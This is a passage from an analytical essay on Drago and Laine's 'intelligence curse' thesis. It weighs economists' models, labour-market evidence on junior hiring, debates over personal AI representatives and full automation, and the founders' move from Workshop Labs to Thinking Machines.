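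Davidson's critique weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument more than Drago and Laine's. Kulveit and colleagues must explain why even owners and presidents would lose control, and falling wages alone do not explain it. They can reply that legal ownership does not guarantee control, but then much of their argument depends on AI failing to serve its owners. Drago and Laine's argument requires only that most people lose power. Davidson agrees that this could happen, and says that a gradual loss of power by everyone except a small elite closely fits the intelligence curse.

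His point about tax is weaker against them, because even if humans kept the income in human hands, a government would still have to decide to share it with people who had little power to demand it. In his first essay, Laine calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That might not take long if the economy doubled every few months, so a little generosity could help people a great deal. But he also cites Walter Scheidel, who found in *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, that large falls in inequality have followed total war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and almost never a deliberate political choice.

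### What economists expect

Formal models support the separation between wages and the labour share. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could leave undone. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. A person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Wages therefore stay above zero while labour's share of income falls toward it.

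Restrepo therefore expects human labour to keep some value, contrary to the essays' worst case, in which people cannot earn enough to live on. That value depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person and how much that power could earn in other uses. But his result also suggests that workers would have little leverage, because growth would hardly change if they stopped working.

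Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are more hopeful about the period before full automation. Their paper *O-Ring Automation* (2025) describes jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. When a machine takes over some of these tasks, the worker has more time for the others, and doing those well becomes more valuable. Pay can then rise as automation spreads. Adding up the tasks that AI can do would overstate how many people it will replace. The effect lasts only while some important task still needs a person, so it strengthens workers' position on the way to AGI but is much less relevant to what follows.

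In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) focus on who owns capital. They argue that building more machines used to make workers scarcer relative to machines and raise wages, which limited how far the owners of capital could pull ahead of everyone else. In their view, this limit disappears once machines can fully replace workers, and people who start with more wealth, save more of it or find better investments keep pulling further ahead. They conclude that only steep taxes on capital or its income could stop this, and that countries would have to coordinate these taxes because capital can move abroad.

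Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) order the priorities differently in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They suggest that governments could first shift from taxing work to taxing consumption. Later, if AI systems produced most of the economy's value and used a growing share of its resources themselves, human consumption would become too small a tax base, and governments would need to tax the AI systems directly. A consumption tax would make the treasury depend on people as customers for a time, though only on those with money to spend.

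Both papers show that a government could raise the money if it wanted to, but neither proposal removes Drago and Laine's reason for doubting that it would. This strengthens the case for introducing such taxes while governments still need people's work.

### Are entry-level jobs disappearing?

Pyramid replacement is the part of *The Intelligence Curse* that can already be tested with labour statistics. If Drago and Laine are right, companies should slow junior hiring before they lay off senior staff.

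*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) is the best-known evidence in their favour. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses appeared where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist their own work.

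Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which draws on résumés and job advertisements from 285,000 American firms with 62 million workers. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for staff to build AI into the business. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers rather than because more left. That is the order Drago and Laine predicted. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, and technology companies were also cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom.

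Danish data suggest otherwise. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But their data end in 2024, when workers mostly had chatbots to help them, and companies in 2026 can give whole projects to AI agents.

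Two years later, American unemployment was still low, at 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). This rules out mass unemployment so far. But the unemployment rate is a poor test of the first stage of pyramid replacement, because a graduate who wanted an analyst's job and took one in a café counts as employed.

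Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out junior jobs that companies decided not to advertise. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, so for now the AI boom may be creating more construction jobs than the number of layoffs companies attribute to AI.

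## Could a startup building personal AI counter the pressure to replace workers?

Drago and Laine's plan for Workshop Labs assumed that people know things about their work and surroundings that AI companies do not. It also assumed that if people put this knowledge into a private model that only they control, they can keep earning from it, and employers and governments will go on needing them. Finally, it assumed that a few determined builders can change which kinds of AI the economy uses. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the company could have sold a useful product and still done little about the intelligence curse.

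### What people know that AI companies don't

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, took the first claim from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because no planner can gather the knowledge an economy depends on, which is scattered among millions of people. In Drago and Laine's example, a corporation overlooks the demand for a coffee shop on a street where one resident keeps hearing neighbours ask for one. In a market, that resident can open the shop.

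They add that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to write it all down. Language models are trained on online text and tend to give what Drago and Laine call "a generic perspective from nowhere". An AI that planned everything would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person", and people would resist that. Drago turned the argument into a business thesis in *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, a September 2025 Future of Life Institute podcast interview that The Cognitive Revolution later republished. He expected a lack of good data on tacit and local knowledge to limit long-term AI progress, and he thought AI companies were moving into web browsers and hiring experts to build training exercises because they wanted that data.

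Hayek was writing about planning a whole economy, though, and an employer who wants to replace one accountant needs only what that accountant knows. Drago and Laine nearly concede this in a footnote, where they accept that someone could take over the world without being able to run it well. Their argument gives a good reason to doubt that a single AI could manage everything efficiently, but a weaker one to expect that each worker has knowledge an employer cannot do without.

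Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig question the premise in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a theoretical model of who should hold the right to make decisions. In it, powerful AI can turn tacit local knowledge into a form that others can own, and can process far more information than a human head office. Both effects weaken the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. The model gives a mechanism by which control could move to the centre, but no timescale. It also applies to what Workshop Labs was doing, since training an AI on someone's emails and documents is a way of recording what that person knows.

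Some knowledge may lose its value even if its owner never shares it. The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked Drago about an AI company offering a low-paid mathematics student hundreds of dollars for each worked proof. Ten months later, Thinking Machines listed mathematics with chess in its mission essay as a field where AI can advance rapidly without people, because the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden. A student who refused the money would have protected very little. Hayek's argument holds up better for a shopkeeper, whose useful knowledge is what customers asked for this week.

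### Who would profit from a worker's knowledge?

Drago planned to address the danger of codified knowledge by making his own company unable to misuse that knowledge. He told Docker that Workshop Labs would use confidential computing, which the essays had pointed to. It would encrypt customers' data on its way to the data centre and decrypt it only in a sealed area of a chip. Customers wouldn't have to take the company's word that it wasn't training a larger model on their work or selling their data to their boss.

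Employers often already have the data, because they control the email accounts and shared documents where office work happens, and they can train or buy their own model. When Docker raised this conflict, Drago replied that about half of Americans work at small and medium-sized businesses, which don't have hundreds of people doing the same job to collect data from. That protects these workers from their own employer more than from an outside supplier, which could train a model on data from many small firms and sell it to all of them.

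Drago wanted privacy to come with a better product, as he thinks it does at Apple, because he did not expect people to accept a worse tool just because it was private. He also doubted that AI companies would pay everyone on Earth a couple of hundred dollars for their data. They may not need to, because many people hand it over in exchange for a more helpful chatbot, a trade Drago warned against.

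A commenter on *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* doubted that the product needed a personal model at all. The commenter wrote that most people have little data that would make an AI much better at their work and that they couldn't simply put in any model's context (the text it reads before it answers). If so, customers would do best with the strongest general model and a folder of their files. Laine wrote in the same discussion that he expected alignment to one user to require fine-tuning, not just prompting, and that he hoped to explain why later. Thinking Machines makes the same claim. Neither text reports testing the two methods on the same person's work, the comparison that matters most for the product.

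### Would better tools buy time?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that post in about an hour and a half in May 2025. He wanted to suggest better remedies for a problem that he did not rank among the most important AI risks. He doubted that local data mattered much. He was also sceptical of any plan to make people working with AI more competitive, because companies already have huge incentives to do that. Such tools also speed up AI research, so they might not lengthen the period in which people still add value. For example, he did not count Cursor, an AI code editor, as progress on this problem.

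Laine replied that the value of such tools depends on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff gives society longer to notice the problem and choose policies, and a fast one removes most of that benefit. But Laine thought people could also use AI to gain wealth and influence before their labour loses its value, even in a fast takeoff, because the same AI progress would let them achieve more in their last year of useful work.

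He also thought the direction of the technology was more open than Greenblatt assumed. He estimated that the race toward AI agents was about 50% a product of culture and accident, rather than 5%. The leading companies had acted on particular beliefs about AGI, and he thought computers would be much worse to use if Steve Jobs had never lived. Greenblatt did not respond to this part, or to Laine's question about Hayek. Another commenter replied that the enormous spending on computing power had made the race much harder to redirect. The same commenter thought automation would unlock more than 99% of AI's value, because a system that replaces a person can also handle the many unusual cases in real work.

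Both percentages are guesses. Still, a company that sells assistance is limited by its customers' need to sleep and by how much they can supervise. Drago did not claim that Workshop Labs could stop the pressure to replace workers on its own. He told Docker that the company "could win everything" and consulting jobs would still disappear, and that he "wouldn't bet the house on any one intervention". He wanted people to be in a stronger position when the change was over. When Docker suggested that consumers would accept AI funded by hidden advertising, Drago agreed that this was the default and said the company existed because the market would not correct it without help.

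### AI representatives and unequal power

Greenblatt's first choice was a rule he called mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to let outside firms fine-tune their best models thoroughly, or deposit the weights with secure third parties that would offer this access. He compared it to rules that separate telephone networks from the companies selling service over them. Under this rule, firms could compete to offer the version most loyal to its user, while the developer still collected a fee and the weights stayed secret. A separate safeguard would block help with biological weapons.

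Such a rule would have helped Workshop Labs, which could have fine-tuned the best closed models instead of relying on open ones. Laine called the rule a great idea. One commenter objected that AI companies get their power from their profits and from using stronger models than they release, and that access to fine-tuning changes neither. Another replied that competition among fine-tuning firms could hold down prices. To address the unreleased models, Greenblatt suggested pressing companies to release new models more often.

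Greenblatt's second choice was an AI representative for every person, to give advice and act on that person's behalf. Drago asked how this differed from the alignment to the user that he and Laine had proposed, and Greenblatt said it did not. Drago and Laine hoped a personal model would keep its owner earning, whereas Greenblatt wanted representatives mainly to help people use the power they already have, for example by investing as skillfully as the rich do or by noticing that a company's shareholders no longer control it.

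That is of little use to someone with no savings. One commenter asked what a representative could do for a manual worker whom robots hopelessly outclass and who has nothing to bargain with. The commenter also expected governments and large companies to win most contests even before robots reached that point, because their lawyers and officials would use the early systems more skilfully than ordinary people. Someone else replied that some of the powerful would try to corrupt a system of representatives, but others would try to strengthen it.

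Jan Kulveit, lead author of "Gradual Disempowerment", made a more general case in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* in June 2025. As an illustration, he supposed that people hold 60% of the world's agency, or power to pursue goals, while companies and states hold 20% each. If every person receives an AI representative, companies and states will surely have them too, and will be able to afford much more computing power.

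Suppose that AI makes each person twice as effective and each company and state ten times as effective. People's 60 units become 120 and the other 40 become 400, so people's share falls from 60% to 23% even though they can do twice as much. Without representatives, it would fall to 13%. The multipliers are invented, but they show how Kulveit can think representatives help at the margin and still deny that they solve the problem.

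Rich companies already hire better lawyers than their customers do, but Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap. Companies currently rely on human brains, so a clever customer can outwit a company whose decisions are no better than those of its best employee. Companies also lose information and time coordinating many people, whereas copies of one AI could share everything. AIs representing individuals would serve millions of people with different goals and might struggle to act together. Kulveit concludes that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens".

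A commenter disagreed about coordination and argued that representatives with shared values could negotiate far better than people do now. Kulveit's research group had tried to study how AIs of unequal ability bargain but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money, so it is still unclear how badly a weaker representative would fare. If Kulveit is right, every customer of a company like Workshop Labs could benefit while customers as a group lost ground. The essays' proposals for stronger democratic institutions address this problem, but no startup can carry them out.

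### Is full automation inevitable?

Mechanize, a San Francisco startup founded in 2025 to automate all work, disputes that anyone can steer AI away from replacing people. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever the obstacles. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as an American and a Frenchman did in 1886 when they found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. They also argue that societies give up a technology only when a substitute works about as well. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which had no equivalent.

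They put AI that replaces workers in the same class as the weapons. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They accept that AI will assist people at first and that governments may delay the replacement of workers, but they want to speed it up for the sake of medical cures and abundance.

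Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replied that technologies do not always arrive when they could. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. This shows that a society can leave an invention unused, but Mechanize's argument depends on competition, and none of the Aztecs' neighbors was using carts to win at trade or war. Drago also found it revealing that a company would recruit for a future it calls inevitable. But if faster automation would save lives, as Barnett and his colleagues believe, they have a reason to recruit even if that future is inevitable.

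Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it while it was still too expensive, and solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. He hopes for a similar learning curve in AI that assists people. Workers threatened by automation would form a "countermarket", just as the market for fast food helps sell weight-loss drugs. Because these workers outnumber the companies that want to automate, developers would get feedback from them faster.

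The comparison has two weaknesses. Solar power replaced coal by supplying the same electricity for less money, but an employer still has to pay an assisted worker's salary. And much of what makes assistants cheaper or more capable, such as better base models, does the same for AI that replaces workers. Drago concedes in a footnote that the countermarket would become much less attractive if ordinary people lost their purchasing power, which is why he wants to start early. His argument also relied on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and agents can now complete whole software projects. He writes that he "cannot guarantee that this approach will work" and that Mechanize cannot guarantee its own approach either.

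Kulveit criticised Mechanize for ignoring how humanity's ability to act together could grow. A civilisation that coordinated better could choose among technologies, and AI might help it do so. A critic answered that such a change could take centuries, while the problem may arrive within decades. Kulveit also suspected that people who had staked their careers on automation would work hard not to see the choice. Another participant replied that the founders had held similar views long before they started Mechanize, and that in any case a motive does not make an argument false.

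The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, because Barnett and his colleagues are mainly talking about where technology ends up, and Drago about the order in which things arrive. A ten-year delay would not refute Mechanize's argument, but it could give people time to secure capital or tax laws while they still have bargaining power. The evidence of simultaneous invention is a problem for both startups, because if someone else would soon have built Mechanize's products, someone else would probably have built personal AI too, at least if it was profitable.

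### Money, talent and open models

In August, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. Investors had valued the company at $500 million earlier in the year, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), which described the deal as a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology combined with the hiring of some staff.

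By September, Google had completed a deal to hire staff from Mechanize. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August and more than ten engineers had also moved there. Mechanize was expected to continue under a new chief executive. The report repeated the $1.5 billion figure from the earlier talks but gave no final price.

Google wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, and a better coding model can assist programmers as well as replace them. The deal is therefore weak evidence about whether full automation is inevitable. It fits Drago's claim that AI companies lack talented people more than money, which is why he thought persuading researchers could change the technology's direction. It also shows how much a rich company will offer to recruit such people for its own projects.

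Access to good models may be a smaller obstacle for startups. Drago told Docker in September 2025 that Chinese open-weight models were only about six months behind the best closed ones and catching up. He accepted that they would lose if one developer's AI shot ahead to superintelligence, but he did not expect them to fall behind otherwise. Greenblatt, however, expected open models to find it very hard to compete with those of the big AI companies.

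A delay of six months might hardly matter to a customer whose personal model had learned much more about the job than a general one had. It would matter more in work where clients choose the most capable system, or if progress became much faster. Open weights also give no special advantage to companies that want to help workers, because a startup that wants to replace them can download the same model. And small companies depend on larger ones to keep releasing weights, since few could afford to train such a model themselves.

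### What did joining Thinking Machines change?

Thinking Machines can afford to build its own models. Murati announced in July 2025 that it had raised about $2 billion, and a year later it released an open-weight model, Inkling. The founders had been adapting a Chinese company's model, and they joined a lab that could build one designed for customisation. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Inkling has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, even commercially. He also found the model's documentation much shorter than he was used to from American labs, with almost nothing of interest about the training data.

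Inkling is too large for most people to run at home. Its weights alone would take up 975 gigabytes at one byte for each of its 975 billion parameters. Thinking Machines promised a smaller version with 276 billion parameters, but that would still need far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

The founders' ideas survived the move to Thinking Machines. In its July 2026 mission essay, the lab uses Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge and objects to a handful of companies deciding the values of every AI. It complains that the usual measures of progress track how long AI can work alone, not what people and machines achieve together. The lab is working on "interaction models", which take in speech and gestures in real time so that a person can interrupt and correct the AI as it works. It cites Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back to its automated production lines so they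 could keep developing the skills needed to teach the machines.

The essay also accepts a good deal of automation: "What a machine does reliably on its own, it should do." That leaves people with the work machines cannot yet do reliably, which could keep shrinking. Drago had described a stricter commitment at Workshop Labs. When Docker asked how he would avoid the change of direction that many people see in OpenAI, he pointed to the company's legal purpose of improving people's economic opportunities, to hiring people who shared that purpose, and to privacy technology that would bind the company whatever its managers wanted. Such a legal purpose does not bind founders who move to another employer.

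The move therefore seems to let the founders pursue the same goal at a larger scale, but it also suggests the limits of a small company. Workshop Labs could write efficient training software, but it depended on others for its base model. Its founders now have far more money and computing power behind their ideas. Because the terms are unpublished, it is impossible to tell whether they needed rescuing or had several good options.

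The larger change may be in who owns the model. Workshop Labs promised a model that only the individual worker could use. Thinking Machines mentions individuals too, but its essay mostly describes organisations that own an AI and train it on the expertise of their staff. It argues that such organisations will do best if they keep developing that expertise instead of capturing it once and replacing the people who supplied it. An employer whose AI has already learned enough from its staff may still decide to replace them, and Drago and Laine started Workshop Labs because they expected many employers to do so.
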